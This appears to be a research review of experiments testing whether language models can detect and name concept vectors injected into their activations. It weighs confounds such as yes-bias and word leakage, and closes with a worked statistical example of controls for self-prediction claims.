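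The replication gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.14 to +0.16 for the average, but this range must come from treating the many injections within each model as independent evidence. If each model counts once, the four extreme models alone imply a margin of at least 1 logit either way. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the next model would do. The models with positive results are not clear cases of detection, because an injection may shift answers to a question about injected thoughts more easily than answers to a question about the Earth.

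In the same replication, the experimenter reversed the questions to test whether injection pushed answers towards "yes" or towards indifference. The new questions included whether the trial was a control trial without injection, and whether the Earth is round. Injection would make the model more certain that the Earth is round if it pushed answers towards "yes", and less certain if it pushed them towards indifference. Individual models again moved in both directions. But when the experimenter sorted all the questions by their logit difference before injection, they found that large differences had shrunk towards zero, whether they had favoured "yes" or "no".

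Hahami and colleagues' result does not fit this explanation easily. If injection shrinks logit differences towards zero, two questions should shift equally only when they start from similar values. The almost identical shifts in Llama look more like a fixed shift towards yes, unless the detection and factual questions happened to start close together. Small models may well differ in how injection affects them. Either way, a detection question needs control questions with a similar logit difference before injection, and a question with an obvious answer is unlikely to have one.

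### Asking where the injection was

Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking a question that cannot be answered with "yes" or "no". In a localisation test, the experimenter shows the model several numbered sentences, injects a vector while the model processes one of them, and asks which sentence it was. A general push towards "yes" does not favour any of the numbers. Godet followed up the critical post with this test and found that the model could still detect injections more often than chance, as Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

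Hahami and colleagues applied the test to small Llama and Gemma models. They moved the injection through every position, so a habit of picking the first or last sentence could not raise the score. With five sentences, chance is 20 per cent. At the best layer and strength, Llama 8B found the altered sentence about 88 per cent of the time and Llama 3B about 65 per cent, while Llama 1B did no better than chance. Llama 8B could thus locate an injection very well, although it had shown no detection at all on the yes-or-no question.

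They also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then fine-tuned the models on the localisation task with ten sentences and tested whether the training helped with comparing strengths. The table gives accuracy before and after training on injected concepts.

| Task | Chance | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
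| Find the sentence, best setting before training | 10% | 15.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the sentence, average before training | 10% | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Find the sentence, average after training | 10% | 60.6% | 34.7% | 28.3% |
| Compare strengths, average before training | 50% | 30.2% | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Compare strengths, average after training | 50% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 48.1% |

A low average across settings does not invalidate a perfect score at one of them, because many combinations of layer and strength may be too weak for the model to notice or strong enough to disrupt it. The low average does show that the model succeeds only in a narrow range of settings.

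The low scores on the comparison task are more puzzling. A model that ignored the injections would score 50 per cent, so the untrained models must have been responding to them, but often by choosing the sentence with the weaker injection. Hahami and colleagues take Llama 1B's improvement after training as evidence of a general ability to read its activations. In another version of the training, which also taught the model to name the concept, its average rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, a large gain that only brought it to about chance.

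Localisation may also be confounded, because injecting a vector into sentence 3 could make that sentence stand out, so that the model is more likely to answer "3" to any question. Unrelated questions about the same sentences, such as which is the most boring or which was written first, would serve the same purpose as the factual controls. If the model answered "3" to those as well, a correct answer about the injection would not show that the model had recognised it.

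### Removing the vector before the question

In Lindsey's and Godet's experiments, the injected vector is still active when the model answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Latent Introspection*, using Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a fixed conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. A language model stores some results of its earlier calculations and reuses them when it processes later words, so the injection could still affect the answer through those results.

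The model almost always answered "no" when asked directly, and the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also explained how a model could have access to its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used four groups of control questions.

| Control questions | Example | Largest shift towards "yes" |
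|---|---|---|
| 16 with a clear "no" | Are you a human? | Under 0.2 points |
| 8 with a clear "yes" | Is the Earth a planet? | Under 0.2 points |
| 6 without a clear answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| 4 that often mislead the model | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

The clear "no" questions would be weak evidence by themselves, for the same reason as Lindsey's, but they are much more informative when combined with the undecided ones. A rise from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent is a shift of about 4.4 logits. If injection had shifted every question by that amount, an undecided question would have gone from 50 to 99 per cent, but the undecided questions moved by at most 8 percentage points on average.

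A disturbance that pulls answers towards indifference between yes and no also fits poorly. To produce the same rise, it would have to shrink the logit difference to about a twelfth. A "no" with a logit difference of −12 would move to −1, and the model would say it was human about 27 per cent of the time. These calculations are rough because the published figures are averages over concepts and questions, but neither simple form of the disturbance comes close to fitting them.

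The four misleading questions, all from Lindsey's list of 20, are harder to dismiss. With several of the prompts, the model's answers to them shifted further toward yes than its answers to the detection question did. With the explanatory prompt, the detection question's shift was larger, at 39.1 points. Injection may therefore alter the model's answers to questions that confuse it, and a question about injected thoughts could be one of those.

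Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also injected random noise of the same size as the concept vectors. Averaged over 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points and concepts raised it by 21.1. The size of the disturbance alone does not explain the effect. But concept vectors lie along directions the model normally uses, so they may interfere with its answers more than noise does, even if the model detects nothing. The control questions are therefore the better test.

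Results on other models varied with the prompt. The explanation that helped Qwen made Llama 3.3 70B report an injection in 97 per cent of the trials without one, and lowered its balanced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. In another experiment on Qwen, the researchers injected a vector associated with harmful behaviour. Answers to the undecided control questions shifted by 16.6 points on average and answers to the detection questions by only 2.0, so the researchers did not count this as detection.

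### Other models, hands and a cow

Lederman and Mahowald wrote control questions that closely resembled the detection prompt, because a question about snakes differs from one about injected thoughts in subject as well as difficulty. They tested two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Without an injection, Qwen made no such claim in 30 trials and Llama made none in 50.

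The researchers injected a concept into a model and found little general shift toward "yes" on simple questions whose answer was obviously "no". They then asked the altered model whether a different model had received an injected thought. At many layers, it said "yes" as often as it did when asked about itself. They interpret this as a tendency to say "yes" to this kind of prompt, and do not count the "yes" answers at those layers as detection.

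Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of the paper, and they now call that analysis incomplete. According to Macar and colleagues' summary of the earlier work, they asked whether an altered model might find the words of the prompt unexpected and infer that something was wrong, and concluded that such an inference could explain some of the behaviour but not all of it. In the revised version, they instead treat equal rates of "yes" to the two questions as a warning about the layer, and base their main claim on layers where the model says "yes" much more often about itself.

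A model that fails the control may still have detected a real disturbance but attributed it to the wrong system, much as someone in a stationary train may think it is moving when the train alongside pulls away. That is a reason to be less strict, but self-knowledge requires the model to identify the disturbance as its own, and this model has not done so.

Lederman and Mahowald chose layers where the answers about another model were mostly "no", which guaranteed that this control would look good there. They therefore checked those layers with other questions, asking whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said "yes" about the hands in 29 per cent of coherent replies and about the cow in 16.3 per cent. Both rates were below its rate for injected thoughts, so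 a readiness to accept strange claims does not seem to fully explain its reports of injection.

The size of the difference is uncertain. On the logit scale, 29 per cent and 53.9 per cent are only about 1 apart, whereas 1 per cent and 29 per cent are almost 4 apart. If the questions about hands and thoughts both started near 1 per cent, most of the shift would be common to both. This comparison is approximate because 53.9 per cent is an average over strengths.

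Measurements inside the network better support the claim that the model detects injections. The researchers converted the activations in the middle layers into word probabilities, as if each of those layers were the last. Even when the model denied an injection that had occurred, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in these layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. On simple questions whose answer was obviously "no", injection lowered the ratio, whereas a general push towards "yes" would have raised it.

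### How the "no" disappears

Macar and colleagues looked for the computation that leads Gemma 3 27B to say "yes" when asked whether a concept has been injected. They first tested whether certain concept vectors point in a "yes" direction, in which case reversing one should produce a "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between the two vectors in each direction. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, the model reported an injection for both directions, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

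They then traced the effect to two groups of features, which they call gates and evidence carriers. Gates are active in normal runs and promote the answer "no". Evidence carriers respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these suppress many of the same gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model claimed an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time.

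Features that promote "yes" had no such effect, so injection works in Gemma mainly by removing a "no". Macar and colleagues regard this as a genuine mechanism for detecting anomalies and as hard to reconcile with a general push towards "yes". It fits more easily with a general weakening of "no", because many of the gates are also active when a text answers some other question in the negative. If the same gates support the answer that the Earth is not flat, suppressing them should weaken that answer too. Measuring the gates during factual questions would show whether they are specific to reports about the model's own state.

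The results on training leave a similar doubt. Before its chat training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection and about 40 per cent of trials with one. After chat training, the false claims disappeared and some correct ones remained. OLMo 3.1 32B changed in the same way during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers conclude that this kind of training produces the ability to detect injected thoughts. But the same pattern would appear if injections only pushed a model towards an even split between yes and no. That push would have little effect on a model that was already nearly undecided, and would become visible only once training had made the model firmly answer "no".

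Macar and colleagues also removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. At a lower injection strength, the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false claims rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model that makes more false claims is already closer to answering "yes", so an injection of the same strength will change more of its answers. This objection applies less to a vector they trained to improve detection, which raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points for concepts that were not in its training, without producing any false claims. That result shows Gemma can learn to tell altered runs from normal ones, although by then it has been trained in exactly this task.

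### The gap in the evidence on Claude

None of these measurements were made on Claude. Hahami and colleagues write that the general shift was absent in the large Claude models, but Lindsey's control supports only the narrower claim that Opus 4.1's answers to unrelated questions did not change. Godet complained that the control data were missing. Lindsey's paper does plot how often Opus 4.1 said "yes" to those questions, but does not give the logit differences.

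A modest shift could explain the number of "yes" answers. With no false claims in 100 trials, the true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or a logit difference of −3.5 between "yes" and "no". A shift of about 2 would raise the rate of "yes" answers to 20 per cent. The same shift would move the logit difference on a control question from −8 to −6, and the model would still say "no" more than 99 times in 100. Lindsey's successes also required the model to name the right concept. A general shift toward "yes" would not make it do so, though the injected vector itself might make the model say the word.

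Lindsey found that concept vectors worked on Claude Opus 4.1 at strength 2. Random vectors produced no reports until they were as large as concept vectors at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, though at strength 4, so a simple "yes" direction is as unlikely an explanation for Claude as for Gemma.

The result that best fits a general shift came when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts. The model said "yes" 20 per cent of the time without an injection and in 42 per cent of 50 trials with one, but only two of the replies after an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept. A disturbance should produce this pattern in a model that only weakly favours "no". A model might also respond this way if it noticed that something was wrong but could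 not tell what.

Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by measuring Claude's logit differences on the detection question and on control questions where the difference starts from a similar value. Lederman and Mahowald's questions about another model and about having hands would be good controls, because they are strange like the original question and their correct answer is still "no".

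## Leaked words, stock guesses and general anomalies in naming injected concepts

Lindsey counted only trials in which Claude both reported an injected thought and named the right concept. A general push towards "yes" would not enable a model to identify the thought as being about the ocean, and with thousands of nouns to choose from, a correct name is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

Luck is not the only alternative, though. The experimenter builds the vector from the model's activations when it is about to talk about the ocean, and researchers routinely use such vectors to make a model talk about a subject. If the vector stays active while the model writes, it makes the word "ocean" more likely whatever the question is. This is concept leakage. In the simplest case, the experimenter adds the vector just before the model computes its logits, and the logit for a word w becomes

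u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

where u is the list of numbers that the model uses to score w. For "ocean" and an ocean vector, the last term is large and positive. If it equals 6, a word with a probability of 0.1 per cent rises to about 29 per cent. Most experimenters inject at earlier layers, and the layers above rework the vector, so the real effect is harder to predict.

The model could therefore succeed without recognizing the injected concept. The disturbance would make it answer "yes", and the vector would then lead it to write the concept's name when describing the thought. Lindsey required the model to claim detection before naming the concept, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the two steps happen in the same order.

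### What wrong names reveal

A model that names an injected concept correctly may have read the concept's content, or it may have detected only that something changed and found the name some other way. Wrong names are better evidence of which happened. If the model reads the content, its errors should be near misses, such as "beach" for "ocean". If it detects only a change, it may make the same guess whatever the concept.

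Lederman and Mahowald tested two models on 821 nouns. Both claimed to detect an injection far more often than they named the right concept.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent replies that claim detection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Coherent replies that name the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| Share of wrong names that were "dog" | 6.0% | 5.0% |
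| Probability of "apple" when asked to "Name a word" | 97% | 0.01% |

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 3,542 were "apple". This may be partly a default answer, since Qwen also answers "apple" almost every time someone asks it to name a word. A default cannot fully explain the result, because "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, and Llama hardly ever gives that answer when asked for a word. The injection itself may make answers about fruit more likely. When Lederman and Mahowald injected ten unrelated concepts, such as "editor" and "reaction", Qwen answered that it had a special interest in fruits in 22.7 per cent of trials, although it normally denies this.

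Qwen's wrong answers other than "apple" also look like stock guesses, because on average they were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

The grading weakens this evidence somewhat. The grading model had instructions to accept any name related in meaning, so "hamburger" would count as correct for "food", and the names marked wrong were bound to be unrelated to the injected concept. The low rate of correct names still counts against the idea that detection involves reading the concept's content, because that rate already includes near misses. A cleaner test would check whether each inexact guess resembled the injected concept more than it resembled other concepts on the list.

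The stock guesses "apple" and "dog" can't explain the correct names either, because neither word was among the 821 nouns. At its best layer, Llama named the right concept in about 40% of the replies that reported a detection. Either Llama had some information about the concept or the word leaked.

### Hints and interrupted injections

If detection and naming depended on the same reading of the activations, anything that helped one should help the other. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by giving the model a hint. In the usual prompt, the researcher explains the experiment and the model's scripted reply is "Ok." They replaced this reply with the concept itself, such as "Bread.", before asking about injected thoughts.

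Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect anything, even after this odd reply. With an injection, the hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gains were from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent in naming and from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent in detection. Llama's largest gains were from 8.1 to 17.4 per cent in naming and from 28.7 to 36.5 per cent in detection. Llama's two gains are similar in percentage points, but its naming rate more than doubled while its detection rate rose by about a quarter.

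The hint helps with naming because anyone who saw a stray "Bread" in the conversation would guess bread. The experiment shows that the models use such clues, but it doesn't explain how they name concepts correctly without one.

To test leakage more directly, the researchers injected the vector only while Qwen read the prompt, removed it before the reply, and counted how often the concept word appeared. Detection hardly changed, but at layers 50 to 90 the word appeared significantly less often than when the injection continued, so much of the naming at those layers depended on the vector still being active. Qwen named concepts best at layer 70, where injections also often made its replies incoherent, as one might expect if the vector was forcing words into the text.

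At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the injection did not significantly change how often the word appeared. This range includes the layers where Lederman and Mahowald find Qwen's claims of detection most credible, because Qwen makes them much less often about another model. Leakage from a vector that is still active cannot explain the names at these layers, but traces of the injection in the model's stored calculations might.

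Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the concept was injected at layers 20 to 35, "apple" and other wrong names appeared about 12 words in, whereas correct names appeared after about 15 words for layer 20 and 43 words for layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model quickly gives its default guess unless the vector has time to push it towards the right word. But a model that had to work out what the thought was about would also name it late, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

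They accept that both models detect injections, and they tentatively describe this as introspection, but they deny that detecting an injection involves reading its content. On their account, the model registers that something unusual has happened and then names the concept by other means. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a real internal signal comes with an invented explanation.

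The researchers have become less sure how the models detect the injection. An earlier version of their paper argued for "direct access" rather than inference, because at some layers Qwen reported injections in itself much more often than in another model. But the prompt about the other model was longer. When the researchers asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it reported injections about as rarely as it had for the other model. With a short prompt about another model, Qwen still often reported injections in itself at a higher rate, but the results depended so much on wording that the researchers no longer argue for direct access.

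### Injecting one concept and asking about another

Leakage of a word cannot help a model if the experimenter supplies the name. The informal replication on 14 open models included a mismatch test of this kind. The experimenter asked each model whether it detected an injected thought about a particular concept, and injected either that concept or a very different one. The measure was

gap = (shift towards "yes" when the concepts match) − (shift when they differ)

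with both shifts in logits. If a model asked about bread can tell what the injection contains, a bread vector should move it towards "yes" more than a satellite vector does.

The test covered 50 concepts, each paired with the five whose vectors were least like its own. No model had a statistically significant gap. For most models, the matching injection caused the larger shift for about half of the concepts, as expected by chance.

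This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion and extends it to smaller models. It's also slightly surprising, because one might expect a bread vector to favour "yes" to a question about bread through association alone. But many of these models had shown no sign of detecting injections, so there was little detection for the content to influence. The test also pooled seven layers and five strengths. Models may detect injections only in a narrow range of settings, as Hahami and colleagues found, so a gap at one or two settings could disappear when pooled with the rest.

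### Naming after the injection has stopped

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that their results do show that the model has information about the injected concept's content. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, they applied the injection only to an earlier part of the conversation, then gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials, so the correct digit varied. A lingering tendency to say "love" would not, by itself, enable the model to pick the number next to "love".

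They measured the result as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the injected concept reduces uncertainty about the model's guess:

I = H(guess) − H(guess | injected concept)

A model that perfectly identified nine equally common concepts would score log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, however often that answer is right. When given an accurate description of the injection, the model scored 0.61 bits, and adding a text about how models might introspect raised this to 1.05. The best of 24 prompts, which used poetic language and a text on human introspection, reached 1.66 bits.

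These scores come from the probabilities at layer 62 of 64, not from written answers, because the signal weakens in the last layers. The table shows the average probabilities behind the score of 1.05 bits.

| Concept | Probability when injected | Average over all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
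| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model's average accuracy was about 30 per cent, compared with 11 per cent by chance, but most of this came from two stock guesses, "programming" and "truth". Together they took 75 per cent of the probability averaged over all nine injections, much as "apple" dominated the wrong names in Qwen3. A model built for writing code may well favour "programming". On the other seven concepts, average accuracy was only about 10 per cent. But "love" was eight times as likely when it was injected as it was on average, which neither a stock guess nor random noise would produce.

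Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist. The model's stored calculations may keep "love" prominent, so that when it reads the list, the line with "love" stands out and the model is more likely to answer with that line's number. The model need not recognise that anyone injected the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their shuffled list rules out a simple tendency to say the word, but not a lingering representation that draws the model to one item.

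Experimenters could test this by asking an unrelated question about the same lists, such as which concept would make the best song title. If injecting "love" made the model choose "love" just as often, its answers to the original question would not be evidence that it had recognised the injection. If injecting a concept affected the choice only when the question was about injections, prominence alone would be a poor explanation.

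The relation between detecting an injection and identifying the concept is also inconsistent. Across the 24 prompts, those that helped Qwen2.5-Coder 32B detect injections also tended to help it identify them, with a correlation of 0.68. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign of a common ability. But the correlations for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B were only about 0.2 and not statistically significant. Even the 32B model identified concepts best with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance. The researchers leave open the possibility that the model detects an anomaly by one process and identifies the concept by another.

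### Altered activations or an altered prompt

A model that detects something without reading its content may be detecting that its activations were altered, or only that something is unusual. In the usual experiment the two always occur together, so a model that notices only that something is unusual gets every answer right. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding trials that left the activations alone but put a strange instruction in the prompt. The instruction included lines such as "You are obsessed with X" and told the model to work X into everything it wrote.

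| Trial | Is something unusual? | Did the researcher alter the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | No | No |
| Altered prompt | Yes | No |
| Altered activations | Yes | Yes |

The researchers first let the models report only an injected thought or no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B rarely claimed an injection in normal trials and often detected real ones, as Claude had done. But both frequently reported an injected thought when the researchers had altered only the prompt.

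The researchers then described all three kinds of trial to the models and offered them three answers. Llama 70B scored close to chance and answered far too often that its activations had been altered. Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original effect with two options but also failed with three. A different wording changed Llama's errors but did not help it. When the researchers had altered its activations, it named the prompt about as often as the activations.

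Singh and colleagues conclude that the two-option test cannot distinguish awareness of altered activations from sensitivity to anything irregular. They expect training could teach a model to tell the two interventions apart.

### Is the altered prompt a fair comparison?

The errors with two options are easier to excuse, because a model could misread the question without misjudging its own state. The researcher says he can put "thoughts" into the model's mind, and an instruction to be obsessed with sushi arguably does that. "No injection" is still the correct answer, because he also explains that he means patterns in the model's neural activity.

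With three options, that excuse no longer applies, but a model can identify the altered prompt just by reading it. Anyone shown eighteen or so sentences about the importance of sushi, followed by an option for a manipulated prompt, would choose that option. If a model doesn't, it has failed a reading task that needs no access to activations, perhaps because it misunderstood the instructions or favoured one of the numbered answers. Its errors on these trials are therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. Asking the model whether its prompt contains a strange instruction, without mentioning injected thoughts, would show whether it had understood the text.

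The two interventions also share a topic but may differ in their effect on the model. An instruction changes the activations through the model's ordinary processing of words, while a vector can push them into combinations that no text would normally produce. If the instruction disturbs the model more than the vector does, a model that can roughly detect disturbance will report the instruction more readily.

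How closely an injection resembles a change in the text may also depend on the layer. An earlier version of Singh and colleagues' paper gives layer 2 of 80 as the best place to inject concepts into Llama 70B. A vector added that early is close to a change in the words, so the later layers may be unable to distinguish the two. Injections at the much greater depth where Lindsey got his best results might be easier to distinguish from text, and they would be a better test of the claim about Claude.

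Singh and colleagues have softened their interpretation since the earlier version, which treated the ability to tell the two interventions apart as a minimum requirement for introspection. They now say that a real self-monitor could know its state without knowing what caused it, and that a model could learn to identify the cause without monitoring itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that an altered prompt changes the activations too, so a model that mixes up the two interventions may have access to its state and be wrong only about the cause.

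### An alarm without a cause

Whether this counts as self-knowledge depends on what the model claims. Someone who feels drowsy may not know whether her medicine or a bad night's sleep is the cause. She would be right to say that she is drowsy, but she could be wrong to say that the medicine caused it.

Similarly, "my activations have been altered" is false when the researcher has changed only the prompt, and a model that says it both then and after an injection does not know that it is true even after the injection. "Something unusual is happening in my processing" could be true in both cases. After an injection, nobody could learn this from the conversation, so a model that reliably reported it would have privileged access to a very coarse fact about itself. Such a report could alert someone checking whether a model's activations have been tampered with, though strange prompts would also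 trigger it and it would not reveal which concept was involved.

Even this limited claim holds only if the model is responding to more than a general push towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald's comparisons with strange questions support the claim for Qwen3 235B at some layers, but results from most of the 14 models in the informal replication give it little support.

Singh and colleagues argue that even reliable detection of injections may not amount to introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect injections accurately without representing anything about the model's own processing. They suggest checking whether a model does more than this by testing it on large activations that no one has altered and on injections that leave the size normal. A model that tracked the intervention would report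 only the injections, while one that tracked size would report only the large, unaltered activations.

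## Applying the controls to a new claim

In an invented study, a research team claims that a chatbot can predict its own choices. Each of the study's 500 items describes someone's problem and offers a cautious option and a bold one, such as repairing an old car or buying a new one on credit. The chatbot chooses an option in one conversation. In another, it reads the same item and predicts what it would choose. The predictions match the choices on 390 items, or 78 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the 28-point difference appears to be evidence of self-knowledge.

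### From 28 points to one

The easiest control is to compare the score with that of a constant answer, which needs no new data. The chatbot chose the cautious option on 320 of the 500 items, so always answering "cautious" would score 64 per cent. Using that baseline halves the margin to 14 points.

For the next control, the team gives the same chatbot the same items but asks what a typical AI assistant would choose. The answers match the chatbot's real choices on 370 items, or 74 per cent, which is 4 points below the original score. A general belief about when AI assistants recommend caution could therefore produce most of that score. But the chatbot may have answered by imagining what it would do itself, in which case the 74 per cent partly reflects self-knowledge. An outside predictor avoids this problem.

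A small classifier trained on the text of the items could serve as the outside predictor and would take fairly little compute, though the team would need extra items to train it. A peer model takes more compute but interprets the items better. The team gives a peer the same text, specifies which chatbot it is predicting, and asks the same question. The peer is right on 385 items, or 77 per cent. The chatbot's advantage is now 1 percentage point, or five items out of 500.

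Running the cheap controls first saves money, because a claim that fails against base rates doesn't need to be tested against a peer model. Passing the cheap controls isn't enough to show privileged access, though, because the model must also predict its own behavior better than the best outside predictor does.

### Testing the last point

Both predictors answered the same items, so the team can compare them item by item. Both were right on 350 items and both were wrong on 75. Only the chatbot was right on 40, and only the peer was right on 35. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard one for comparing two classifiers on paired data like these. The test uses only the 75 items that exactly one predictor got right and ignores the other 425.

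If the predictors were equally accurate, each disputed item would be like a coin toss. Let b be the number that the chatbot alone got right and c the number that the peer alone got right. Each disputed item adds 1 to b − c or subtracts 1 from it, so under equal accuracy this difference would average zero, with a standard deviation of √(b + c). The test divides the difference by that standard deviation:

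z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (40 − 35) / √75 ≈ 0.58

The usual threshold is 1.96 in either direction, which two equally good predictors would exceed about 5 per cent of the time. They would reach 0.58 or more in either direction over half of the time, so this result is not evidence of an advantage. The chatbot needed to win at least 46 of the 75 disputed items to reach the threshold.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs each. The simple version above gave false positives in up to 5.4 per cent of cases, slightly more than the intended 5. A common alternative, the exact conditional test, never exceeded 3.7 per cent but missed more real differences. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which never exceeded 5 per cent and found real differences almost as well as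 the simple version. The choice can matter in close cases, such as a medical study they re-analysed, where the simple version gave a p-value of 0.033 and the exact test 0.053. With 40 items against 35, all the versions agree.

Treating 78 and 77 per cent as results from separate sets of items would give a z of only 0.38. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because the two predictors tend to succeed on the same items. In this study, the gain is about the same as from more than doubling the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this improvement "free" and recommends paired comparisons wherever practical.

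The team can apply the same test to the earlier controls. The 14-point margin over always answering "cautious" gives a z of at least 4.1, however the right and wrong answers are distributed, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The z for the 4-point margin over the answers about a typical assistant depends on how many items only one of the two methods gets right. If there are 100 such items and the self-predictions are right on 60 of them, z is 2.0. If there are 150 and the self-predictions are right on 85, z is 1.6. A published claim should therefore include these counts as well as the percentages.

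### How many items would be enough

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the chatbot's margin runs from about −2.4 to +4.4 points. The study is therefore evidence against an advantage of 5 points but not against one of 3, so it does not show that the chatbot has no advantage.

Before collecting data, the team could have calculated how many items it needed. Let p be the share of items in dispute and d the true margin between the predictors. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics package, gives a formula from Connor (1987). For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of items is approximately

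n = [(1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²)) / d]²

The first term allows for chance differences between equally good predictors. The second allows for chance differences when the margin is real, and its 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting that margin, called the test's power. In this study, 15 per cent of items are in dispute, so p is 0.15. Detecting a one-point margin then takes about 11,800 items, and a five-point margin about 470. A margin one-fifth as large needs about 25 times as many items because the number of items grows with the square of 1/d.

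With 500 items, the study had about a 9 per cent chance of detecting a true one-point advantage, so a non-significant result was likely whether or not the chatbot had one. Card and colleagues give a similar example, in which a test with 500 items, a true difference of 2 points and disagreement on 10 per cent of items has about 25 per cent power. When a test that weak finds a significant difference, it overstates the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average, because only samples that exaggerate the difference reach significance. Small studies of self-knowledge can therefore miss real advantages and exaggerate the ones they report.

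The team should choose the smallest margin worth detecting before it sees the results. A one-point advantage would have little practical use for someone who could ask the peer instead, but it would matter to someone testing whether any privileged access exists. The team also needs to estimate the share of disputed items, preferably from a pilot study. Card and colleagues warn against calculating an experiment's power afterwards from its own observed effect.

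These calculations assume that the items are independent. If the team wrote 100 problems in five wordings each, it would have 500 items but far less information than 500 separate problems would give. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the margin of error up to three times as large on a real test. The team should therefore treat the five wordings of each problem as one group when it estimates the margin of error.

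### When a control misleads

A peer can predict less accurately than the chatbot because it had less evidence. Suppose the team's chatbot has a hidden instruction to favour cheap options in its prompt when it predicts its own choices. A peer without that instruction will mispredict some of those choices, and the chatbot will seem to have privileged access when it has only used information in its prompt. Similarly, if the team fine-tunes the chatbot on records of its choices, it should fine-tune the peer on the same records. An outside predictor can also have too much evidence. For example, the probe that Singh and colleagues trained on pairs of names received far more examples than the models did.

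A tie near the bottom or top of the scale is weak evidence. In the May 2026 version of their two-option test, Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, whether they had altered its activations or its prompt. Equal rates near zero don't show that the model confuses the two, because it may have detected neither. Near the top of the scale, if the chatbot and the peer both scored 98 per cent, each would have only ten wrong answers, and neither could show much of an advantage. A pilot can reveal this problem while there is still time to change the items.

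Control questions can also be too easy. As in the tests of injected concepts, a control can seem to rule out a confound only because the model favored one answer too strongly for the confound to change it.

Trying many prompts and reporting only the best one can make chance variation look like an advantage. If the chatbot and peer are equally accurate, each test has about a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the chatbot. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is about 40 per cent. It would be somewhat lower for 20 wordings of the same items, because their results would be correlated. The problem is common when researchers compare many models. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, re-analyses a public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

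The team could instead choose its prompt on one set of items and test it on another, or report every prompt. Singh and colleagues tried two wordings of each question about altered activations. Their main figure shows the wording that reproduced Lindsey's original effect, and they give the results for the other in an appendix. That choice is reasonable for a re-examination, because without the effect there would be nothing to explain. It would be harder to defend in a paper claiming the effect for the first time.

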